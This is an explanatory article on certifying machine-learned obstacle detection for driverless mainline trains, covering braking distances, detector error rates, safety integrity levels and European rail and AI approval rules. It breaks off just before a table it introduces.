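# Safety certification of machine-learned perception in railway control

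## What does a driverless train have to see, and what does rail safety demand of it?

Automatic train operation uses technical systems to do some or all of a train driver's work. Railways rank it by grade of automation (GoA), from 0 to 4. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes these grades and shares its name with a German research project on driverless regional trains in which the institute took part. At GoA 0, the driver runs the train on sight without any automation. At GoA 1, the driver still drives but has technical help in some situations, such as braking. At GoA 2, the train runs by itself between stops, while the driver starts it and operates the doors. At GoA 3, there is no driver, but an attendant looks after the doors and can take over the driving. At GoA 4, the train needs no staff on board, though a control centre can intervene.

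The hard step is from GoA 2 to GoA 3, because after it nobody has the job of watching the line ahead. Some metros have taken that step without using cameras to replace the driver. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025), which presents images for developing person detectors, likens metros such as Nuremberg's to horizontal lifts, because their trains run in tunnels and other enclosures and so need no equipment for detecting people. An open line has level crossings and long stretches without a fence, and *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) considers fencing a mainline network too expensive to justify. A driverless train on an open line therefore needs a perception system, which is the sensors and software that detect what is on and beside the track ahead.

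### What signalling already covers

Signalling keeps trains apart by dividing a line into sections and, in normal running, letting only one train at a time into each. An independent train protection system brakes any train that exceeds its permitted speed or distance. The common system in Europe is the European Train Control System (ETCS), described in the European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020). Trackside equipment tells the on-board computer where the train must stop and what slopes lie on the way. Several times a second, the computer calculates how far the train would travel if the emergency brake were applied now, using pessimistic assumptions about speed measurement and brake delay. When the remaining distance is no longer enough, the computer applies the brakes, whatever the driver is doing.

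Every input to that calculation concerns the train, its route or the slope of the line. A person on the track, a stalled car or a fallen tree changes none of these inputs, so the computer would let the train run into any of them at full permitted speed. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain SystemComponents* describes a project in Germany's rail digitisation programme. The project's train runs under full ETCS supervision, so its object detection does not need to deal with collisions between trains.

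According to Eurostat figures cited by Tagiew, 64.5% of railway deaths in the EU in 2021 came from moving trains striking people and 34.3% from accidents at level crossings. Collisions between trains and all other accidents together made up the remaining 1.2%. These figures exclude suicides, of which there are more than 2,000 a year. Tagiew splits the level-crossing deaths between pedestrians and cars, and estimates that roughly 70% of fatal accidents are collisions with a person and 24% with a passenger car.

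### Track, obstacle, signal

A driver watching the line does several jobs at once, and developers have to separate them. *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (2023), from Europe's Rail, an EU research partnership of railways and suppliers, sorts these jobs into 21 situations, including flooding, buckled rails and damage to the overhead line. Most of the safety argument depends on a few basic functions.

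The system first has to find the train's own track, which engineers call the ego track. Near a station, the camera image may show many pairs of rails, and the software must work out which pair the switches have set for the train, using a digital map and the train's position. A mistake at a switch can make the train brake for somebody standing safely beside another line, or fail to brake for somebody on the ego track. If fog or an awkward layout means the software can follow the track for only a short distance, the train should slow down until it can stop within that distance.

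A driverless train must also detect obstacles, which means finding objects and judging whether they are in its way. Europe's Rail gives the example of a car near a level crossing, which is an obstacle if it is standing on the rails but not if it is waiting at the closed crossing. Because there is no agreed definition, Europe's Rail counts as an obstacle anything on the train's own track that presents a surface of about 50 by 50 cm to the train. It acknowledges that this definition fits a fallen tree poorly. The system also has to classify what it finds, because the right reaction differs. For a person, the train sounds its horn and brakes without weighing the consequences further, but it may keep going towards a small animal. Because a crouching person can resemble an animal or an object, Europe's Rail suggests a cautious default reaction to anything above a certain size.

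On lines without ETCS, a trackside lamp or board gives the driver permission to proceed, so software would have to read these signals. It would have to identify the signal for the train's own track, which is difficult where several lines run side by side or snow covers the lamps, and then convert the signal's display into a permission that the train protection system can use. A misread signal would enter the protection system as a wrong permission, and no later check is likely to correct it. In 2023 the partnership had not yet decided how reliable signal reading or track finding must be.

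### How far ahead

A train that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops after a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). The distances in the table assume that *a* is 0.7 m/s² and exclude reaction time. The last column gives the height in pixels of a 1.8 m tall person at the stopping distance, as imaged by the camera that Tagiew and colleagues mounted on a locomotive. That camera has a resolution of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and a horizontal field of view of 85.7°, and the calculation assumes no lens distortion.

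| Speed | Braking distance | Height of a person in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | about 90 m | 21 pixels |
| 120 km/h | about 790 m | 2.3 pixels |
| 160 km/h | about 1,410 m | 1.3 pixels |

Real stopping distances are longer. Each second of delay at 160 km/h adds 44 m. In a European Railway Agency calculation, a three-coach passenger train at that speed, on wet rails and a 1% downhill slope, needs 2,107 m to stop, measured from the first prompt to brake. The train covers about 580 m of this in the 13 seconds that the calculation allows the driver. A 600-metre-long freight train needs 2,189 m from only 100 km/h.

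A person one or two pixels high is too small for any detector to recognise reliably. *SynRailObs* (2025), a study of detectors trained on synthetic railway images, reports that obstacles 70 m away filled fewer than 20 pixels, and that detection scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from about 0.7 within 15 m to about 0.4 near 75 m. A longer lens enlarges distant objects but narrows the view. To show the person at 1,410 m about 20 pixels tall, the same sensor would need a view only 7° wide, and the track would soon leave the picture on a curve. *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* (2023) therefore proposes a zoom camera on a movable mount. LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, is accurate but reaches only 250 to 500 m, according to Dominguez Sanchez, Diaz Ortiz and colleagues in *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway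 Monitoring* (2025). Their own camera-based method has a range of 250 m, but they say trains need more than a kilometre.

The same formula gives the maximum speed for a given detection range. With a range of 250 m, a train can stop from about 67 km/h. Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026), on a Dutch trial in a shunting yard, reports a detection range of 50 to 70 m for people in good daylight, which is enough for roughly 30 to 36 km/h at the same deceleration. Trams need less range because they brake harder. *The Autonomous Siemens Tram* (2021) gives a stopping distance of about 80 m from 50 km/h. The tram reliably detected a pram at only slightly more than that distance, and the developers limited it to 40 km/h near pedestrian crossings.

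Human drivers cannot recognise a pedestrian a kilometre ahead either. In German field experiments summarised in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025), drivers typically detected a person at 240 m by day and at less than 60 m at night. On a fast line, a driver therefore often cannot prevent the collision, but early detection can make it less severe. Tagiew gives the example of a train at 130 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² for a stranded car. Detection at 652 m or more prevents the crash. With detection at 350 m, about the greatest distance at which the car's driver can hear the horn, the train still hits the car at nearly 90 km/h on these assumptions, but that driver has between eleven and twelve seconds to get out.

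### How a network learns, and how it errs

Developers now build obstacle detection around a trained neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. These values come from examples rather than from a programmer. People first collect images and draw a box around each person, vehicle or signal mast. A training program then runs an image through the network, measures how far the network's boxes are from the drawn ones, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The parameters usually stay fixed once the network goes into use.

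A network can do well on its training images by fitting their peculiarities, so developers hold some images back for testing. *OSDaR23* (2023), a public collection of railway recordings, has 1,534 annotated frames. Dominguez Sanchez and colleagues used 70% of the collection for training, 15% for validation, which guides choices between designs, and 15% for the final test. A detection typically counts as correct if the area shared by the network's box and the annotated box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

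Their long-range module scored close to 100% on buffer stops, which they attribute to the few training and validation examples being very similar. Road vehicles appeared in the long-range validation images only at 200 to 250 m, and the module detected none of them. Such scores depend on the chosen images as well as the network, so they apply to a railway line only as far as the images resemble that line.

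An obstacle detector can miss an obstacle that is present, or raise a false alarm by reporting one that is not. For each candidate object, the network outputs a confidence value, and developers choose the threshold above which the train reacts. Lowering the threshold helps the system detect a faint figure in the rain, but it also causes more false alarms from shadows and bushes. Raising it reduces those false alarms but makes the system miss more people. Tagiew points to the two useless extremes, a system that always reports an obstacle and so misses nothing, and one that never reports anything and so raises no false alarms. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other, while a better sensor or network can reduce both.

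Because the track is nearly always clear, even a low rate of false alarms per frame would stop a train often. A camera taking 25 frames a second delivers 90,000 an hour. If one empty frame in 10,000 produced a false alarm, and each alarm applied the emergency brake, the train would make nine emergency stops an hour. Many trains cannot release the emergency brake until they have come to a halt, and the stops delay other traffic and damage the vehicles. Tagiew concludes that false alarms must be much rarer than misses. A developer who sets a very low detection threshold to miss fewer obstacles will soon get too many false alarms.

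### Hazard rates and integrity levels

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident, such as a train protection computer failing to command the brakes when it should. The hazard rate is how often a function fails dangerously per operating hour, and the tolerable hazard rate is the highest rate accepted. Rail standards group tolerable hazard rates into four safety integrity levels (SIL), each of which also sets how rigorous the development must be. The first two columns below give the bands from *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), and the third converts the rates into time.

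| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour and function | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | from 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | from 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 2 | from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 1 | from 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 years |

The years refer to continuous operation of a single unit. On the Copenhagen metro, speed control is a SIL 4 function and door control is SIL 3. The target for ETCS on-board equipment is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

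Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare these rates with the 80 to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for, and find that the models fall far short. The gap is real, but the two figures are in different units. Accuracy is a share of cases, while a hazard rate counts events per hour, so converting between them requires knowing how often the case arises. In *safe.trAIn*, a talk on the German project, the Siemens engineer Zeller (2025) uses the probability of failure on demand because regional trains rarely meet an obstacle. This is the chance that the system fails on one occasion when it is needed. For obstacle detection, it equals one minus recall, the share of obstacles present that the system reports.

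Suppose a train meets an obstacle every 1,000 hours and the detector misses one in a hundred. Dangerous misses then occur at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per hour, just outside the SIL 1 band. To reach 10⁻⁸ per hour on the same line, the detector could miss only one obstacle in 100,000. On a line where obstacles are a hundred times rarer, the original detector, still missing one in a hundred, would have a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, inside the numerical band for SIL 2. An hourly rate for perception thus depends on the line as well as the equipment.

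The figures also do not distinguish random failures from systematic ones. A memory chip wearing out is a random hardware failure. Engineers can estimate from experience how often it happens, and a second chip will probably not fail in the same hour. A systematic failure comes from the design and recurs whenever the same circumstances do. Tagiew and colleagues included a person lying on the tracks in their images because earlier open collections had no such case. A network trained only on upright people might miss that person in frame after frame, on every train with the same software. The hundreds of frames taken on the approach to an obstacle are therefore not independent chances to detect it.

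### Why the proof comes first

Railways want evidence about such failures before a system enters service, largely because of the physics of trains. Trains need about five times the braking distance of road vehicles and cannot steer around anything, so there is hardly any way to recover if the system misses an obstacle at long range. A train may also carry several hundred people, so Zeller gives the perception system two safety aims: to protect people on the track, and to protect passengers from a collision with something heavy, such as a truck or a landslide. European law formalizes the demand for evidence by requiring the on-board control equipment to pass a risk assessment called the Common Safety Method.

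Nobody could supply that evidence for every line in all weathers, so developers define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of line, speed, weather and light in which the system is meant to work. The German AutomatedTrain project limits its domain to trains without passengers, running at no more than 40 km/h under full ETCS supervision on lines without level crossings. At 40 km/h the braking distance is 90 m (see the first table), which present sensors can roughly cover. Developers then assemble a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the stated use. Fraunhofer IKS drew up the safety case for safe.trAIn as a diagram that connects each safety claim to its evidence.

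If the industry's own account is right, no trained network has yet completed this process and entered regular safety-critical use on the railway. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, of the train manufacturer Alstom, wrote in September 2026 that railways apply AI only where safety does not depend on it. Their example is maintenance analysis, such as predicting faults in track circuits and in the machines that move switches. Detecting obstacles on the rails needs a higher integrity level because lives are at stake, "which is why AI is not used currently", they wrote.

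## What do the approval rules require, and where does a trained network not fit?

European rail law requires evidence of safety before a train goes on the market. It does not ban trained networks from safety functions, but the usual ways of producing that evidence assume software that people specified, wrote and can read. A manufacturer using a trained network follows the same procedure as other manufacturers but has difficulty at certain steps.

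### Authorising the whole train

Article 21 of Directive 2016/797, the Interoperability Directive, sets out the authorisation procedure (European Union, 2020). The applicant seeks authorisation for a vehicle or vehicle type. *Artificial intelligence* (2023), by the French rail safety authority EPSF, notes that equipment containing a learning algorithm gets no authorisation of its own. EPSF is one of the national bodies that handle these applications.

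The application names the network or networks where the vehicle will run, called the area of use. If they are all in one member state, the applicant may apply to that state's safety authority. Otherwise the EU's railway agency decides, after the national authorities concerned have checked the file against their own rules. The file must contain evidence that each subsystem meets the EU's essential requirements, that the subsystems are compatible with one another, that their integration is safe, and that the vehicle suits the network. For an obstacle detector, safe integration is the hard part, because a camera that is fully compatible with the train's computers can still miss people.

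The authority must tell the applicant within a month whether the file is complete, and must decide within four months of receiving all the relevant information. If it refuses, it must give reasons, and the applicant can ask for a review and then appeal. National authorities can issue temporary authorisations for any test runs the applicant needs to show compatibility.

An authorisation also states conditions of use and restrictions, so an authority could approve a train only for speeds up to 40 km/h, or exclude running in fog. An upgrade needs a new authorisation if it may harm the vehicle's overall safety level. Retraining a network can improve detection in snow and worsen it at dusk without any change to the code, so an operator could hardly assume that new parameters are a routine software update.

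The technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs) are binding EU rules that set out the technical detail for each subsystem. Tagiew and Balaji, who work at a German federal research centre but do not speak for the regulator, place a vision system under on-board control-command and signalling. The TSI for that subsystem requires a risk assessment under the Common Safety Method. For a long time it contained no more specific requirement for such systems. Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, found no requirements for obstacle detection in the TSI of the time or in national regulations. A year later, EPSF found no requirements for machine learning in the TSIs or the French national rules. Without a specific rule to comply with, the applicant has to make the whole case through the risk assessment.

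### Three ways to accept a risk

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out the Common Safety Method. Whoever wants to change the railway, whether an operator, an infrastructure manager or a manufacturer, is the "proposer" and is responsible for the assessment. The proposer first judges whether the change is significant, considering the worst credible result of a failure, the novelty and complexity of the change, how well it can be monitored and reversed, and what it adds to other recent changes. Rosić and colleagues consider replacing a driver's eyes with an obstacle detection system clearly significant.

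For a significant change, the proposer defines the system and its environment, enters all reasonably foreseeable hazards in a hazard record, and shows that the risk from each is acceptable. The regulation provides three principles for showing that a risk is acceptable, and the proposer may combine them.

The easiest way to show that a risk is acceptable is to follow a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls the hazard when correctly applied. If a suitable code covers a hazard, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis. The code must be widely recognised in the railway domain, or the proposer must justify it to the assessor's satisfaction. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) states that no universal rule set exists for safety-critical machine learning in rail or any other industry. Thomas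 and Conrad expect some existing railway rules to help, but only alongside an explicit estimate of the risk. A proposer could in principle use a road-vehicle standard, such as ISO/PAS 8800, but would have to show that it controls the hazards of a train.

Another option is to compare the new system with a reference system. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and surroundings must also be similar to those of the new system. Thomas and Conrad rule out driverless metros for most purposes because these run in a protected environment. The remaining candidate is the human driver, whose suitability as a reference is in dispute.

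Where neither principle covers a hazard, the proposer must estimate the risk explicitly from the frequency and severity of the accidents the hazard could cause. For technical systems, the regulation gives design targets, which EPSF summarises. If a failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, typically one that affects many people and causes multiple deaths, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is low enough. For a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a train meets an obstacle every 1,000 hours, as in the earlier example, its detector could miss one obstacle in 10,000 under the 10⁻⁷ target and one in a million under the 10⁻⁹ target.

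The regulation allows a less strict target if the proposer can show that the country's existing level of safety will not fall. This exception could determine whether obstacle detection is approved, because today's level of safety depends on drivers who often see a person too late to stop.

### Who checks the proposer

An assessment body examines how the proposer applied the method and the results. The body must be competent and independent, but the European Commission's regulation allows it to be an internal unit of the proposer's organisation. The body must not dictate which of the three principles the proposer uses. After receiving the body's report, the proposer must justify in writing any conclusion it rejects, and then signs a declaration that all identified hazards are under control. After that, the national safety authority may request further checks or analyses only if it can demonstrate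 a substantial safety risk.

The arrangement depends heavily on the assessor's competence, and few assessors have that competence for trained networks. EPSF states in the foreword to its note that it has no expertise in machine learning.

An approval is also hard to reuse elsewhere. Other assessors are obliged to accept an earlier safety report only if the system will work under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions. A braking computer meets much the same conditions on any line, but for a camera, a change in vegetation, signal gantries or winter light is a change in environmental conditions.

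The United Kingdom kept the European Commission's regulation when it left the EU, but now publishes a separate version with any amendments of its own, so the two texts can diverge. Operating rules already differ. Rosić and colleagues report that a driver in Great Britain who notices leaves on the track must take appropriate measures and inform traffic control, while many other countries have no such rule. A perception system that takes over the driver's duties would therefore have to detect somewhat different things in Britain.

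### What the rail standards require

Three European standards describe how developers should produce the evidence. EN 50126 covers reliability, availability, maintainability and safety throughout a system's life, from concept and risk analysis to operation and disposal. EN 50129 requires a safety case for safety-related electronic signalling systems. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, governs software. Developers who follow it work from requirements through a design to source code, check each step against the one before, and test the result.

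EPSF states the assumption behind this, which is that the result will be as expected if people have written a complete set of rules and the computer stores and executes them correctly. Correct code does not give the same assurance for a trained network, because the result also depends on parameter values that no person chose. EPSF therefore also wants proof that the training was sound.

EN 50716 mentions artificial intelligence but, as Thomas and Conrad note, gives no guidance on when developers may use it, within what limits, or how they should implement and certify it. In 2021, Dmitriev and colleagues described three problems concerning traceability, test coverage and verification, which Thomas and Conrad apply to train perception.

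### Parameters that belong to no requirement

The documentation for conventional safety software lets an assessor trace a requirement, such as braking when the train exceeds its permitted speed, to a part of the design, then to a few lines of source code, then to tests. The assessor can also trace from the tests back to the requirement. If a line of code belongs to no requirement, someone has to explain what it is for.

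A network also has source code, but its few lines of arithmetic are the same whatever the network has learnt. Its ability to detect people comes from its parameters. No engineer can pick out the parameters that implement a requirement to detect a person lying between the rails, because each result depends on many parameters and each parameter affects many results. Thomas and Conrad conclude that developers cannot give this part of the software the traceability that the standards require.

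The requirement is still implicit in the training images, which suggests a partial solution that Schleiss and colleagues proposed in 2022. Developers divide the operational design domain into many small pieces, called micro-ODDs, such as a person standing on the train's own track at dusk in rain. For each piece, they show that the training data contain suitable examples and that the network performs well on separate tests. An assessor can then trace a requirement as far as the data and the test results.

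The repair produces many pieces, each with its own data. Five kinds of light, five kinds of weather, ten kinds of object and ten distance bands already make 2,500. The trail also still stops short of the parameters. Thomas and Conrad hope that methods for explaining networks could identify which parts of a network are active in each piece, which would extend the trail.

### One image runs nearly all the code

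Software standards also require developers to measure how much of the source code their tests execute. This is useful because conventional programs handle different cases with different lines of code. For example, if a program has a separate instruction for wheel slip but no test includes wheel slip, that instruction never runs during testing. The coverage report then reveals a missing test, or perhaps a function that the requirements don't include.

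A very small network shows why this fails for machine learning. The network below takes a four-pixel image as input and has two computing units and 13 parameters, ten in the units and three in the score.

```
for each of the 2 units:
    total = bias of this unit
    for each of the 4 pixels:
        total = total + weight × brightness of the pixel
    signal = max(0, total)
score = bias + weighted sum of the 2 signals
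if score > threshold:
    report "obstacle"
else:
    report "clear"
```

The program has nine instructions, not counting the "else", which only marks the alternative. For any single image, it executes eight of them, since it runs through both loops, produces a score, and triggers one of the two reports. A second image with the opposite result brings coverage to 100%.

Replacing the 13 trained parameters with random numbers makes the network useless, but one image still executes eight of the nine instructions. Coverage is the same for good, bad and untrained detectors. A full-size network repeats such loops many millions of times but adds few new branches. If a programmer writes the "max" step as a separate branch, a single image will normally exercise both sides, because some of the many units have positive totals and others negative ones.

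The code contains no instruction specific to people lying on the track, so code coverage does not reveal whether the tests include them. Researchers have looked for other measures of coverage, such as the share of the network's units that the tests activate, but Thomas and Conrad find that none is generally accepted. Requirements coverage is easier to adapt, because developers can write a set of test cases for each micro-ODD.

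### A model that reviewers cannot read

Standards for safety software also rely on human reviewers, who check whether the requirements and code are accurate, consistent and traceable. Reviewers sometimes find errors that no test would have triggered. For a trained network, they would have to read a very long list of numbers. Thomas and Conrad consider human review of such a model very restricted or impossible, but they regard the verification objectives as at least partly achievable because testing can replace some of the review.

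Explanation methods might give reviewers something to inspect. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues show an example from Grad-CAM, a method that colours the pixels that most influenced a result. A network has classified a picture as a train, and the colours highlight the bogie, the frame that carries the wheels. A reviewer could use such a picture to catch a gross mistake, such as a detector that reacts to a person's shadow and ignores the person.

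The same authors warn against relying for safety on methods that explain a network after training. These methods produce a representation of the network's reasoning, which can differ from what the network computes, and they depend on mathematical assumptions that somebody has to check. They argue that, for now, the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation is to use a model simple enough to understand directly, such as a decision tree. That advice suits an interlocking, where expert rules work well, but it helps little with camera images, because simple models recognise objects in them much worse than networks do.

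Much of the system still fits the existing rules. Developers can use EN 50716 as before to trace and verify requirements for the computer, the timing, the program that executes the network, and the code that reads the camera and commands the brakes. Rosić and colleagues propose that the technical equipment should reach at least the integrity level of other on-board control equipment. For the network itself, Thomas and Conrad think that micro-ODDs and careful checks of the training data might support "basic integrity", the class below SIL 1, or possibly SIL 1. This is their judgement, and they have not demonstrated it on a real detector.

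### Copies of a network share its errors

Railways use a well-tried method to build a dependable system from less dependable computers, in which three computers do the same calculation and the system follows the majority. Suppose each computer has a dangerous hardware fault once in 100,000 hours, and the system shuts out a faulty computer within an hour. The chance that two particular computers fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. There are three pairs, so the total is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is lower than the rate SIL 4 allows.

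The multiplication is valid only if the faults are independent. EN 50129 accepts such calculations for random hardware faults if designers rule out common causes such as a shared power supply. It has no comparable calculation for systematic faults, so it requires development methods that become stricter with the integrity level. These methods include the reviews and tests that work poorly for networks.

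An error of learning is a systematic failure, including under the definition in the European Commission's regulation. Suppose a network misses people lying in snow. If three computers run that network on the same image and vote on the result, they do the same arithmetic with the same parameters, and all three report a clear track. The chance of a miss is the same as with one computer. Giving each computer its own camera provides slightly different images but does not fill the gap in the training data. Redundancy could help only if the channels failed on different obstacles, and a developer would have to demonstrate that.

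### The French authority's conditions

In an October 2023 note, EPSF set out what it would expect from an applicant whose train contains a trained model. EPSF presents the note as an initial collection of thoughts, so it is not binding, but it is a rare example of a rail regulator going through the problem requirement by requirement.

The note distinguishes models that advise a person from models that act on safety with no person checking each result. For an advisory system, such as one that looks for cracks in rails and suggests repairs, EPSF relies on the maintenance worker's judgement and asks for training, a stated accuracy and some other means of confirming or rejecting the model's findings. EPSF also recognises a weakness in this arrangement, which is that a worker can question a crack the system reports but has nothing to question when the system misses one.

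Reading signals for a driverless train belongs to the other group. Within that group, EPSF discusses only models that supply information to a separate control program, which then decides what the train does. It defers models that make the safety decision themselves, because they need more study. It does not ban them, but the deferral favours designs with a separate control program. The note covers a network that reports "person on the track" to conventional braking software, but not one that turns camera images directly into brake commands.

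The most demanding of the note's four requirements is that the applicant must determine and demonstrate an accuracy level for each output of the subsystem, within a stated scope of use. An output counts as accurate only if it is both correct and on time. EPSF illustrates this with an imaginary detector that reports a clear track, a human, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. The train brakes for the solid objects, but for smoke it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed to avoid stopping beside a fire. Confusing a human with an animal does no harm because the train brakes either way, but if the detector mistakes a human for smoke, the train speeds up towards the person. The safety argument must therefore include the accuracy of the "clear" and "smoke" outputs, because an average over all six would hide the dangerous errors.

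EPSF traces wrong outputs to three sources. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true boundary between, say, a signal that shows "clear" and one that does not. The training data may leave out situations that occur on the line. Training may also stop at parameters that are better than close alternatives but not the best available. Applicants must justify their choice of model, describe how they trained and validated it, and show that the data represent the scope of use. They must also run the validation tests on the hardware configuration that the train will use.

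To address ageing, the applicant must also have a process for monitoring accuracy in service. Accuracy can fall because a sensor wears out, somebody fits a tinted windscreen in front of the camera, or the infrastructure manager introduces a new type of signal gantry. EPSF leaves open whether certification should also be reviewed periodically.

After an accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the model did. The developer therefore has to freeze the parameters before the train enters service, and the train has to record the model's inputs in a robust "black box". A network that kept learning in operation would not meet this requirement, because investigators could not recover its state at the time of the accident. French operators report more than 20,000 safety events a year to the safety authority, EPSF, which also wants to be able to learn from those that involve trained models.

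Finally, people must have the skills and tools to examine the model's outputs critically. A specialist team can take its time and bring in outside help, but somebody also has to decide soon after an accident whether the model might have caused it, because if so, every train with the same software may have to be taken out of service.

Developers can already meet some of these requirements, such as freezing parameters and recording inputs, with ordinary engineering. The difficulty lies in demonstrating accuracy, and EPSF attaches seven open questions to that requirement, including how many tests would be enough. In the conference paper *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at EPSF find a formal proof of accuracy hard to envisage with current methods and assume that the demonstration will be partly statistical.

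This departs from the logic of EN 50129, which gives systematic faults no failure rate. The departure is defensible because, although a network repeats an error whenever the same circumstances recur, one can estimate from a sample how often those circumstances occur. The quality of the estimate depends on how well the sample represents the line, which is why EPSF raises that question so often.

### How the AI Act reaches a train

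The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes extensive duties on "high-risk" systems. An obstacle detector can be high-risk, but the Act does not impose the usual duties directly on the maker of a train. Discussions of rail often leave this out. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, for example, write that many railway applications are high-risk and that this brings strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight.

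The reason is how the Act treats products that already have their own safety laws. Annex I lists these laws in two sections. For products under Section A, such as medical devices, the high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product law. Section B contains mainly transport laws, including the Interoperability Directive. Under Article 2(2), nearly all of the Act does not apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. The exceptions are the rule for classifying systems, a provision on testing, and a group of final articles that mostly amend the transport laws. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirm that such systems are "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act.

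The European Commission's *Article 106* page sets out the AI Act's amendment to the Interoperability Directive. The Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts future acts under that directive, including new TSIs, on AI systems that are safety components. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The obligation falls on the Commission, and the requirements will apply to manufacturers once they appear in a TSI or a similar rail act, possibly in a form adapted to trains.

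The Digital Omnibus kept this structure but changed several details. The amendment to the Interoperability Directive has applied since 27 July 2026. The rule for classifying AI in Annex I products as high-risk will apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so machines are now treated much like trains.

It also narrowed the term "safety component". Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or automation no longer counts if that use has nothing to do with safety. Any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, so a developer could not exempt an obstacle detector by calling it automation. A program that only chooses an energy-saving speed below the permitted limit probably would not count.

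The most useful change for developers is a new Article 60a on tests in real conditions. Member states may allow such tests for AI in Section B products, to check whether a system meets the Act's high-risk requirements. To do so, a state must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The developer and the competent authority must agree on a test plan, and the tests must also comply with rail law. If its own country chooses to take part, a developer could collect evidence on whether its system meets the AI Act's requirements before any TSI contains them.

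### Guidance still in preparation

The closest thing to general technical guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It takes its basic ideas from IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic systems, and divides the development of an AI system into acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and generating outputs. It acknowledges that code coverage does not work for trained models and instead recommends protective system architectures, training methods that make models more robust, and monitoring during operation. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe the report as an interim document, and a more detailed successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still under development when they wrote their paper.

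The documents specific to rail are narrower. DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a German specification from 2025, describes how to define and maintain an operational design domain for AI in rail. DIN SPEC 91516, also German, deals with human driving performance as a basis for specifying AI, and Tagiew and Balaji hope it will become a full standard. Neither covers the whole process from training data to authorisation. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues judge that existing laws and standards together still do not give clear guidelines for AI in safety-critical railway use. An applicant who wanted to rely on TR 5469 as a code of practice would have to justify it to the assessment body for each hazard.

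## How well must it detect obstacles, and should the human driver set the standard?

Applicants must show that obstacle detection is accurate enough, but the rail rules don't set a figure. Researchers and project teams have proposed their own figures, which differ widely, partly because they use different measures and partly because people disagree about whether a machine should match a human driver or match other safety equipment.

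### Targets per hour and per obstacle

Some researchers apply SIL 3, a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, to obstacle detection as a whole, but agreeing on such a target is difficult. In *Risk And Safety Analysis Of Main Line Autonomous Train Operation*, Rangra and colleagues (2018) analysed example functions at GoA 3 and 4 to identify why safety targets for them are hard to set. They worked on a French project with the operator SNCF and the manufacturer Alstom.

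The German project ATO-RISK, whose results Braband and colleagues published in 2023, worked through the functions more systematically. Its analysts asked how each function could fail, assigned the resulting accident a severity class, allowed for anything else that might prevent the accident, and read a tolerable hazard rate from a matrix. They chose this method because Germany lacks the accident data for a full calculation. Uncertainty in a few inputs can shift a calculated rate by more than a factor of ten, the width of one integrity level. According to Thomas and Conrad, the levels run from SIL 1 to SIL 3 depending on the function, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. In slides on work in progress, the French research institute Railenium (2022) gave "Monitor Environment" as an example of a SIL 2 function.

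The integrity level a function needs depends heavily on how much credit it gets for other safeguards. Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025), in *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions*, set integrity levels for the software that drives a train automatically, and left perception to another team. If that software drives the train too fast, train protection applies the brakes, so the software's own target can be lower. Even so, they could not confirm the designers' assumption that basic integrity would be enough for the driving module. Obstacle detection has no such backup. Fences and crossing barriers make it rarer for a person to be on the track, but when someone is there, only the obstacle detector can make the train brake in time.

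The safe.trAIn project used a different unit, the probability of failure on demand. Building on the work of Braband and colleagues, it set this at 1%, so the detector may miss one obstacle in a hundred. Whether this is stricter or more lenient than SIL 3 depends on how often a train meets an obstacle. If a train met a dangerous one every 10,000 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, missing 1% of them would give 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses per hour. That is ten times the SIL 3 limit and on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The table shows the largest share of obstacles that a detector could miss under each target.

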